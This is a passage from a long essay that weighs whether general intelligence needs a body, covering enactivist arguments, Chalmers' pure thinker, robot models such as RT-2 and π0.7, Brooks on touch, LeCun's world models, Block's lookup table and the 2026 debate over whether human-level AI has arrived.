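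In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that organisms, unlike algorithms, manufacture themselves. They also live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, so that even identifying the problem is hard. An algorithm has a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data, however much of it there is. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend this argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). According to the editorial *Varieties of agency*, they conclude that algorithms have no genuine cognition because they have no problem of relevance to solve.

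One can put the argument in premises.

1. Things mean something to a system only if they can be good or bad for the system itself.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system itself only if it has to maintain itself to go on existing.
3. Programs don't maintain themselves.
4. So nothing means anything to a program.
5. A system to which nothing means anything can't work out what is relevant in an open-ended situation.
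6. General intelligence requires working out what is relevant.
7. So programs can't be generally intelligent.

If this argument is sound, it also excludes most robots, because it requires something like life, and having a body is only part of that. Müller reports the enactive theorist Ezequiel Di Paolo's view that robots have no desires or goals because they have no precarious life to lose. Adding a camera and motors to a computer wouldn't change that, so a robot that passed Harnad's T3 might still fail the enactive test.

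The premise that programs don't maintain themselves holds for the programs people build now. An agent that had to earn the money for its own servers and repair its own code would come closer to maintaining itself. Ishita accepts that a non-biological system could have something at stake. Jaeger's standard is harder to meet, because such an agent still wouldn't make the parts it runs on.

Premise 5 extends the argument from meaning to intelligence, and it has the least support. If it were true, programs should fail when nobody has told them what matters. But a coding agent that repairs a large program has to find a few relevant lines among thousands of files. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time on open-ended research questions more efficiently than human experts did. Jaeger could reply that code and experimental data are still small worlds. That is a fair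 reply, but accepting it would mean making a large concession, that mathematics, programming and much of science don't need a living body.

Ishita's other evidence includes the reversal curse. A model that has learned in training that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may not be able to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Ishita suggests that models fail this way because nothing is at stake for them. But the researchers who named the reversal curse also found that models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, which points to a problem with how training stores facts. Linking the failure to stakes would also require showing that a similar system with something at stake doesn't fail.

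### Chalmers on thinkers without senses

Chalmers argues that thinking doesn't require even the capacity to sense. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they couldn't feel each other. He held that the man would still know he existed. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that human thinking depends on the senses, but they allowed that angels could think without them.

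Chalmers argues that a system that thinks only about arithmetic, and perhaps proves that there are infinitely many primes, seems conceivable. He presumes that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. He then considers five possible reasons, which are strong theories that all thinking depends on the senses, the environment, tools, the body or movement. For each theory, he finds good support only for the weaker claim that some thinking depends on that factor.

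He acknowledges that a pure thinker's understanding would be limited. It could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and form hypotheses about what causes its thoughts. But it couldn't fully grasp *red* or *painful*, or perhaps *walking*, and it could think about Barack Obama only under some description. If it could exchange text with people, it could pick up the name "Obama" as most people do and learn history and science from what it read, though its understanding of red would still be incomplete.

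The argument relies heavily on the presumption that thinking without a body is possible. People could once conceive of water that wasn't made of hydrogen and oxygen, and thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that ties it to living bodies. Chalmers answers that if a system met every ordinary condition for thinking but lacked this hidden nature, its "schminking" would matter about as much as thinking does. This is a strong reply in the case of intelligence, since a schminker could solve the same problems.

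A pure thinker, with no inputs or outputs, wouldn't be generally intelligent by most definitions. Nobody could give it a problem, and under Legg and Hutter's measure it could never do anything to earn a reward. General intelligence in their sense requires interaction, but exchanging text would be enough.

### Flying without flapping

People who deny that intelligence needs a body often compare intelligence to flight. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but an engineer who had seen only birds, bats and insects might have concluded that flight requires flapping. In the same way, intelligence might need a body only in the animals that evolved it.

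The analogy with flight shows why we can't infer that a feature is necessary just because natural examples have it. But it can't show that intelligence can do without a body as flight can do without flapping. An aeroplane still needs lift, and an enactive theorist could say that intelligence needs self-maintenance in the same way.

The analogy with flight also assumes that people recognise intelligence by its results, as they do flight. Müller asks whether cognition is more like adding numbers, which a computer really does, or growing apples, which it can only simulate. Producing proofs and working programs is like adding numbers, because a proof is just as valid whatever produced it. If intelligence is the ability to produce such things, the analogy is a good one.

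### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Ma and Narayanan try to avoid analogies. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that a system with all four would meet five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's, and that it could have all four without a body. For learning, they cite programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error, and for prediction, they cite language models.

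Their example is an agent that lives on a server and has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It browses the internet, writes and sells software, keeps notes in files, and tracks which methods earn the most. A human sets the goal and carries out the agent's direct instructions, such as transferring money or passing a bot check, but contributes no ideas.

If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system can have them without a body, then a body isn't necessary. The other claim in the paper's title, that intelligence requires grounding, doesn't follow as easily. It would require showing that nothing could be intelligent without the particular properties that need grounding. The paper notes that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but this leaves open what else would satisfy them.

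None of the five definitions mentions a body, so the list isn't obviously rigged. But three of them come from psychologists describing people, and they had no reason to mention a body because everyone they studied had one. Leaving it out doesn't show that intelligence can do without it, so Ma and Narayanan have to show for each property that it doesn't depend on a body. They do this well for prediction and learning, where working systems exist, and fairly well for causes, where programs can experiment on software.

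They come close to assuming their conclusion about motivation. They treat motivation as a directive to move towards states with higher value, and in their example a person supplies the goal. An enactive theorist would deny that this is motivation. They also assume that computing and energy cost the agent almost nothing. This removes the one thing in their example that might have threatened the agent's existence, and the enactive theorist thinks such a threat is what matters.

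They also say that an agent with no physical environment needs no physical intuition, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. By that standard, a program that mastered one small simulated world would count as generally intelligent, though few people would call it that. A digital agent that could handle a very wide range of digital problems would avoid this objection, but a person can handle those and physical problems too, such as a blocked sink. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. They even expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, which looks doubtful given what systems without bodies did later in 2026.

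### Is survival just another goal?

Ma and Narayanan answer the enactive view by arguing that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". Survival requires intelligence because the physical world is complicated and keeps changing. A hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could require it too.

This reply overlooks that a chess program still exists after losing a game, while a bacterium that fails to maintain itself dies. A bacterium must survive to have any aims at all, so survival isn't one aim among several.

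It is much less clear that the difference affects what a system can do. People often think best about things that have no bearing on their survival, such as chess problems, and some knowingly risk their lives for a cause. An enactive theorist can say that these concerns grew out of more basic ones. Even so, a concern can still guide intelligent behaviour when it no longer serves survival, and a program might have concerns that never did.

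Ishita's definition requires that errors have consequences for the system's "persistence or goal achievement". A coding agent is set back from its goal when its mistake makes a test fail, so it arguably meets the definition even though its existence is not in danger.

Where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is, so the enactive theorist can't show that a program's goal belongs to the programmer just by pointing out that the programmer supplied it. People get hunger and love for their children from evolution and upbringing, not by choice, yet these concerns are still their own. A better test is what the goal does inside the system. If it shapes the system's plans, makes it look for new methods when old ones fail, and persists when circumstances change, then success matters to the system in the sense relevant to intelligence. Success and failure may not feel good or bad to the system,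 but if that is the enactive theorist's objection, it is about consciousness, which a system might lack and still solve unfamiliar problems.

### What would count against each side

Bakshi argues that general intelligence needs much more than a better program, and makes five predictions, each with the kind of test and the result that would refute it. Enactive theorists could likewise name, in advance, a task that they predict only a self-maintaining system can do. If a program on an ordinary server then did the task, that would be evidence against their theory. If they say instead that no performance could be evidence against it, the theory may still be right about meaning or minds, but it gives no reason to expect a program to fail at any task.

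If systems without bodies kept failing at problems that don't involve moving or handling objects, and giving them bodies fixed this, that would be strong evidence that general intelligence needs a body. A fair comparison would have to account for the extra information that a robot's camera and hands supply. Chalmers suggests giving a text-only model the same information in words. He expects that a powerful enough model would then do about as well on questions in text, and notes that GPT-4 scored similarly on standard exams with and without vision.

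Exams suit a text-only model, however. A harder test would train two similar systems on the same experiences, one by acting and the other by studying a complete record of the first one's actions and sensations. If the system that acted could cope with unfamiliar situations and the other couldn't, that would be strong evidence that a system can learn something from interaction that it can't learn from any record. To find out whether the interaction has to be physical, researchers would need to repeat the test with one pair in a simulated world and another in the real one.

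## What changes when language models are given cameras and robot bodies?

Companies now train the leading language models on pictures as well as text, and often on sound and video. The same methods let a model use pictures from a robot's camera, so engineers can test what a program that learned mostly from human text does when it has to move things.

Before a language model can process a picture, software cuts the picture into small squares, and a network called a vision encoder turns each square into a vector of the same length as the vectors the model uses for words. A 224-by-224-pixel picture cut into 14-by-14-pixel squares becomes 256 vectors. The model receives these vectors and the text as one sequence, and it still learns largely by predicting the next token. It can predict the caption "a brown horse in a field" more accurately if the vectors distinguish horses from cows, so training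 adjusts the network until they do.

A minute of video, sampled at one frame a second, would produce 15,360 vectors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model whose encoder compresses recent frames into the same number of vectors however many frames there are.

This training links the word "horse" to pictures of horses, which a text-only model doesn't have. But a model given a picture may make little use of it. Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would rely on each source according to its reliability, so it would rely less on a blurred picture than on a sharp one. The models adjusted their reliance in the right direction, but only 11 to 82 per cent as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

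### Writing a program for a robot

Engineers mainly connect language models to robots in two ways. Either the model writes a program that controls the robot, or it outputs the movement commands directly.

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, to write programs that control robots. They gave it no extra training. Its prompt listed the routines it could use and showed a few instructions with matching code. One routine used a camera to find a named object and returned its position. Another picked up an object and put it down somewhere else.

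In one example, the instruction was to keep moving a red block to the right, 5 centimetres at a time, while it was to the left of a blue bowl. Codex wrote a loop, which in simplified form is:

```
while x("red block") < x("blue bowl"):
    place("red block", 5 cm further right)
```

Suppose the block starts at 10 centimetres and the bowl is at 22.

1. The program looks up both positions. Since 10 is less than 22, the arm moves the block to 15.
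2. The program looks up the positions again, and the arm moves the block to 20.
3. Since 20 is still less than 22, the arm moves the block to 25.
4. The block is now to the right of the bowl, so the program stops.

The prompt contained no example of such a loop. The program checks both positions every time, so it would also work if somebody moved the bowl halfway through.

Here a program-writing program has moved a real object. The detector uses the words "red block" to find a block without a person reading them, so the words work much as the file name "auth.ts" did in the example of the failing tests. But Codex received no picture, and its parameters stayed the same whether the arm succeeded or dropped the block. Searle could repeat his answer to the robot reply, which was that whatever writes the symbols is still only matching shapes.

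Liang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, running each task 50 times. Some tasks took several steps, such as putting blocks in matching bowls, and others required exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. They compared their method with CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations.

| What was unfamiliar | Several steps: CLIPort | Several steps: Codex's programs | Exact positions: CLIPort | Exact positions: Codex's programs |
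|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Details such as which object or corner | 37% | 98% | 0% | 73% |
| Details and instructions | 0% | 80% | 0% | 62% |

CLIPort did better only when it had practised placing things in exactly those positions. Codex had learned from human text and code what "diagonal" means and how to calculate one, so it could follow instructions that CLIPort's demonstrations didn't cover.

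People had supplied the routine that grasped the objects, so the method left the hardest physical part to other software. Liang and colleagues also showed real robots drawing shapes, sorting toys and working in a kitchen, but gave no success rates for them. Codex's programs couldn't respond to anything the detectors couldn't describe, such as whether a path was bumpy. Codex would also have struggled to build a house out of blocks, because its prompt had no examples of complex structures.

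*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) surveys later systems that learn to write control programs from videos, or revise them using feedback while the robot is running. But *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still identifies the link to the physical world as the main bottleneck. Code is made of separate symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and partly unpredictable, and depend on its shape, its calibration and what it touches.

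### Movements as tokens

A vision-language-action model produces the robot's movements directly, without a separate program. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built one in *RT-2* by treating movement as another language. At each step, the model outputs a short row of whole numbers that specify how far the robot's hand should move and turn in each direction, how wide to open the gripper, and whether the task is finished.

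Each continuous quantity has 256 possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, each value would cover a little less than a millimetre, and a number near the middle would mean no movement. Software turns the numbers into motor commands, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces the next row. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters. It was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on remote computers, and it could update the robot's movements only one to three times a second.

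Brohan and colleagues started with models already trained on pictures and text from the web. They then mixed in demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen, and tested the resulting models, called RT-2, in about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than RT-1, a much smaller model that had learned from the same demonstrations. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1.

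RT-2's advantage over RT-1 was greater when an instruction used an idea missing from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to the person with glasses. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often on such tasks. A version that wrote a short plan before moving chose a rock as an improvised hammer.

Pretraining on human data seems to have been essential. When Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from random weights on the robot data alone, it performed very poorly. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because there were too few robot demonstrations to train a network that size. Continuing to train on web data while the model learned to control the robot also worked better than switching to robot data alone, apparently because it kept the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

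But RT-2 didn't learn any new kinds of movement from the web. It could pick up an unfamiliar object or put it in an unfamiliar place, but only with motions like those in its robot data.

### Why folding laundry is hard

RT-2's limits fit Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines are often good at tasks that people find hard, such as playing chess, but often bad at tasks that people barely think about, such as picking up a chess piece.

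In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox partly to a lack of data. Evolution made people so good at handling objects that they can't explain how they do it. Nobody posts instructions online for moving your arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could fully describe it. A model can therefore learn from text that pans need scrubbing without getting the information it needs to scrub one.

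Physical Intelligence tested its models on everyday tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. When Holson published the tasks in September 2025, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. In December, the company showed robots using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a sock inside out and going through a self-closing door. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, in addition to the robot data the model had already learned from.

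The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average and got 72 per cent of the way through the tasks. A comparison model that had trained on pictures and text, but not on the company's large collection of robot data, received the same new data for each task. It completed none of the tasks and got 9 per cent of the way through on average.

Together with the RT-2 results, this shows fairly clearly that human text and pictures help a robot work out which object an instruction refers to and what to do with it, even when the object is new. They help much less with the movement itself, which a robot has to learn mainly from examples of physical action.

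### New appliances, new robots and a car factory

Physical Intelligence's next major model, π0.7, combines skills more flexibly. It has about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a model that Google had trained on text and images. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a short, smooth path, whereas RT-2 chose its movements from a list.

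Ai and colleagues also included failed attempts in their training data, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The model could then learn what a clumsy attempt looks like, and at test time the researchers could ask for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes.

Physical Intelligence's blog post *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company hadn't collected demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the researchers trained the part of the system that plans the steps on what the person had said, and the robot could then do the task without help.

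A researcher named Shi described an early air fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after half an hour spent improving the wording of the instructions, as reported in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the person who found the right words. The task also wasn't entirely new to the model. After a long search, the company found two recordings of its robots closing air fryers, along with some related footage from a public collection.

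A laundry-folding test is stronger evidence that skills can transfer. The model controlled a pair of heavy industrial arms, and its training data contained no examples of folding with those arms. It had learned to fold on much smaller robots, so repeating their motions wouldn't have worked. The arms folded T-shirts with 80 per cent success, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*. People with an average of 375 hours' experience operating robots by remote control did about as well when they first tried the task on these arms.

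Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The model could control a humanoid robot's whole body, though its dexterity still lagged (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). In November the company released version 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 gives some individual figures in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

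| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large improvements, but they still fit Moravec's observation that abstract reasoning is easier for computers than perception and movement. In the same year, an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and one of the best robot models failed at sweeping up in nearly half its attempts.

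The new model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them in a container in the order the line needed them. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a trial to show the idea could work, and that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. On a line that needed 1,000 brackets a day, that success rate would mean 40 failures a day.

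Commercial use is still at an early stage. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence had no revenue, though it was in talks that would value it at about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company said that "real-world robotic applications are not easy". In the same month it opened its latest models to outside developers, who can adapt a model to their robots by uploading their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

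### The missing sense of touch

Brooks, who built robots in the 1980s and 1990s that worked without a complete model of the room, is doubtful about humanoids. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were collecting the wrong data. Tesla and the robot maker Figure planned to train their robots mainly on videos of people using their hands. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip.

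He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see and could feel with the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

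Brooks disputes that large amounts of data will solve the problem as they did for speech, pictures and text. Engineers in those fields, he points out, already had good ways to record and transmit what mattered. The telephone industry, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has comparable methods for touch. He predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but that doesn't affect the evidence about touch.

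Progress since then has been faster than his article suggests. He had cited Holson's tasks as examples of what people do without thinking, and Physical Intelligence's robots did several of them within about three months, using simple grippers instead of humanlike hands. Ai and colleagues list camera images and the robot's joint positions as the inputs for π0.7, with no touch sensors. Joint positions can give some indirect information about contact, because a gripper that stops before fully closing is probably holding something.

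These results show that robots can do more without touch than Brooks implied, but they don't refute his main claims. A success rate of 52 per cent is far from human dexterity, and the robots learned largely from examples of robots acting, not only from videos of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) used video on a much larger scale. It announced in August that it had pretrained a robot model on more than a million hours of first-person video, about 170 years of a person's waking life, and that performance improved predictably with more data. This trend could continue for a long time without reaching the skill of a human hand, especially if the videos leave out something the hand depends on. Brooks's forecast about profit is also unresolved.

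### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text can't produce humanlike intelligence because text contains too little of what people and animals know about the physical world. Before they can talk, babies learn that unsupported objects fall. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

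Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that human speech transmits about 39 bits per second, while the retina sends the brain roughly 10 million. But the amount of raw data is a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, and blind people become generally intelligent without visual data.

LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. He thinks it should predict a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel. If a glass is about to fall off a table, a useful model predicts that it will hit the floor and probably break, not where each splinter will land. A robot could try several actions in the model and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

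Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that LeCun helped develop, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. This supports LeCun's claim that learning from video can greatly reduce the need for robot data, though the tasks were much simpler than making a sandwich.

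Physical Intelligence has since combined the two approaches. For each step of a task, a world model generates pictures of what the robot's cameras should show once that step is done, and π0.7 tries to make the scene match. A picture can show how to hold the handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. The world model produces images, which LeCun regards as wasteful, and it started from an image generator trained on web data. Its success suggests that predicting the physical world is useful, but not that a system must learn to do so without language.

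### Does physical experience improve understanding?

These experiments mostly measure how knowledge from language and pictures helps robots. There is much less evidence that robot experience helps a model understand language or physics.

Robot training can even make a model worse at language. "PaLM-E: An Embodied Multimodal Language Model" reports that smaller versions of PaLM-E, one of the models that Brohan and colleagues turned into RT-2, lost much of their language ability when they were also trained on images and robot tasks. The largest version kept nearly all of it. This shows that a big enough model can learn both, but not that learning one improves the other.

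The evidence that pictures and video help is stronger. Xu and colleagues' comparison of word ratings suggested that visual training helps, and V-JEPA 2 helped a language model answer questions about videos it was given. But a model might use a video well without getting better at written questions, such as whether a tall stack of plates will stay up on a moving tray.

Predicting video might not teach a model the laws of physics either. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity. A video model could likewise learn what falling objects usually look like and still fail on an unusual case, such as a ball dropped inside a falling lift.

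A better test would train one copy of a language model on extra text and another copy on an equal amount of robot experience. Researchers would then ask both the same written questions about unfamiliar physical situations. If the copy with robot experience did clearly better, it would have learned something about the world that more text couldn't easily supply.

### Grounding, or sensors attached to borrowed concepts?

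RT-2 was trained on words and pictures before it learned to control a robot arm. This is close to what Harnad said would not work, because he thinks grounding has to build up from the senses. π0.7 combines a large model with a smaller network that produces the movements. Ai and colleagues train the large model to predict movements in coded form, so the robot data changes the internal states it uses for language. The smaller network takes those states as input, but its errors don't change them, so training only that network on robot data would seem more like attaching a body to borrowed concepts.

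The order of learning seems less important than Harnad suggests. Someone can read about air fryers for years before using one, and the phrase "air fryer" still refers to the machine on their counter. Harnad could reply that this person already knew baskets and heat from experience. That is a real difference between the person and a robot. It raises the question of which of the robot's other words connect to things, but it doesn't justify dismissing the connection the robot has.

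Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions give a better way to decide. A robot's internal states must carry causal information about the cup in front of it, which its camera supplies. Training must also have strengthened those states because they carried that information. States that track the cup help a robot learn from demonstrations, because the person's hand went to where the cup was. One could still say that the states track the person, since training rewards the robot for matching what the person did. The case that they track the cup is stronger when rewards depend on the result, since a robot that misjudges the cup's position fails to pick it up whatever anyone believes. Physical Intelligence used such rewards to train specialist models, and then trained π0.7 on those models' attempts.

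The robot's movements must also depend on the word. If it reaches for the cup whatever anyone tells it, it is responding to the cup but not to the word "cup". Some robots do ignore instructions in this way. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot model in a scene where only the instruction showed which task to do, and it did the right one in 97 per cent of trials. When the layout of the scene also identified the task during training, the model learned to rely on the layout, and it never followed an instruction that no longer matched it. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, an earlier model than π0.7, followed the changed instruction only 28 per cent of the time.

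The contact claim is false of a robot that picks out the right object because of the word, including an object it hasn't encountered before. People taught it the word, as they teach children, but its use of the word now depends partly on the object and can fail because of it. The word is grounded in Harnad's original sense, because the robot can pick out what it refers to, though none of these robots comes close to passing T3.

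So far, cameras and robot bodies connect a language model's words mostly to things a robot can see and grip. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues estimate that around a thousand well-chosen words might be enough to define the rest of a dictionary, but a robot can't learn all of those words in a kitchen. A robot can now find a sweet potato and load it into an air fryer, but it can't taste, so what its model has learned about "sweet" still comes from people.

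## How could genuine intelligence be told from a good imitation?

People usually judge intelligence by what someone says and does. A sceptic can accept that programs now prove theorems and control robots, and still say the programs only imitate intelligence. The sceptic then has to explain what, apart from behaviour, separates imitation from genuine intelligence.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keep those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and store them in the machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with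 the conversations that match everything typed so far.

The machine would pass an hour-long conversation test whatever the judge asked, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. But the judge would still have 50 turns with 10¹⁵ choices each, so the table would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

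Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass if its memory filled the universe. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore grows about 100,000-fold every second. He deliberately overestimated how densely the machine could store data, which gave it about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. The longest test it could pass is then:

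610 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds

The machine also needs time to fetch its answers, because no signal travels faster than light. Allowing for this cuts the limit to about 27 seconds.

Block had already accepted that his machine might be impossible to build. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to answer sensibly, which would make anything with that ability intelligent, even a machine that could exist only under different laws of physics. His example shows that we can't tell from behaviour alone how something produces its answers, and he concludes that how it produces them matters to whether it is intelligent. Shieber's result shows that a real machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for several minutes can't be using a complete table, so a sceptic can't dismiss it on that ground.

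Block doesn't require an intelligent machine to work like a person. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects only to a machine that echoes other people's intelligence. In another of his examples, Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is secretly passing each one's moves to the other.

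Block says that if people gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its programmers', just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that being made by people prevents a program from being intelligent.

### Why a trained network can't be such a table

Gilestro compares Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, with its training text, which takes up at least 4 to 15 terabytes, or roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model can't have stored all of that text. Block's lookup table would also need replies to conversations that nobody has ever had. It would have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the model could store in its roughly 10¹² bits.

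This rules out a complete table, but a model can still memorise particular passages and test questions. Compression isn't the same as understanding either, since file-compression programs understand nothing in the files they shrink. Block also suggested a hybrid combining a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA. He thought it might do as well in a long test as most people, who get bored or stop listening.

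In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further, saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent. People can dismiss Block's machine because they know exactly how it works, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how a language model works, and experiments on models' internal states have found more than stored answers. Block said only that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, and wished he could say more about what that was.

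### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued that machines can be generally intelligent. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and Chen and colleagues applied the same standard to machines.

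Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two. The mathematical proofs that came later in 2026 are at least candidates for the third.

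Daily Nous quotes many of their answers to objections, and its readers challenged several of them.

| Objection | Chen and colleagues' answer | A reader's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking still had a body and acted on his own initiative |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could be intelligent | In a new situation, general intelligence may require forming new goals |
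| Models invent facts | People have false memories and state them confidently | An expert can often say where their own answer might be wrong |
| Models need too many examples | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | A child learns language from far less |

A 2022 study cited by Gilestro weakens the challenge about invented facts, because the models in it estimated fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right. Daniel Story, another reader, makes a better objection, which is that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but call that standard biased towards humans when it includes moving and handling objects. They could avoid the inconsistency by leaving movement out of the definition, but their claim would then be narrower. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also accuses them of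 redefining artificial general intelligence, and says that success on individual tasks isn't enough to show it.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive tasks" is circular if those are just tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too. Feser instead defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

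Feser then compares AI to stage magic. However convincing a trick is, the audience knows it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce that. He says computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols. This is close to Searle's Chinese room argument. But we don't know which physical processes can produce intelligence, so we can't rule out computation as we rule out sleight of hand. Feser could answer that no purely physical process can, but then his argument depends on that much larger claim. The comparison also fails when a program writes a valid proof, because the proof is real, whereas a magician only appears to saw someone in half.

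In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Tech Policy Press), Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to test language models by whether their text looks thoughtful, because engineers designed them to produce text that looks thoughtful. Salvaggio would rather say that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law. The circularity objection is a good one against judging a model by a pleasant conversation, but it is weaker when the test is a question the engineers didn't have the answer to, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics.

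Salvaggio also accepts that the phrase "as if" matters little in programming, because code either runs or it doesn't. It matters more when language is supposed to express something beyond itself. For example, a model can write as if a police officer had beaten it, even though this never happened.

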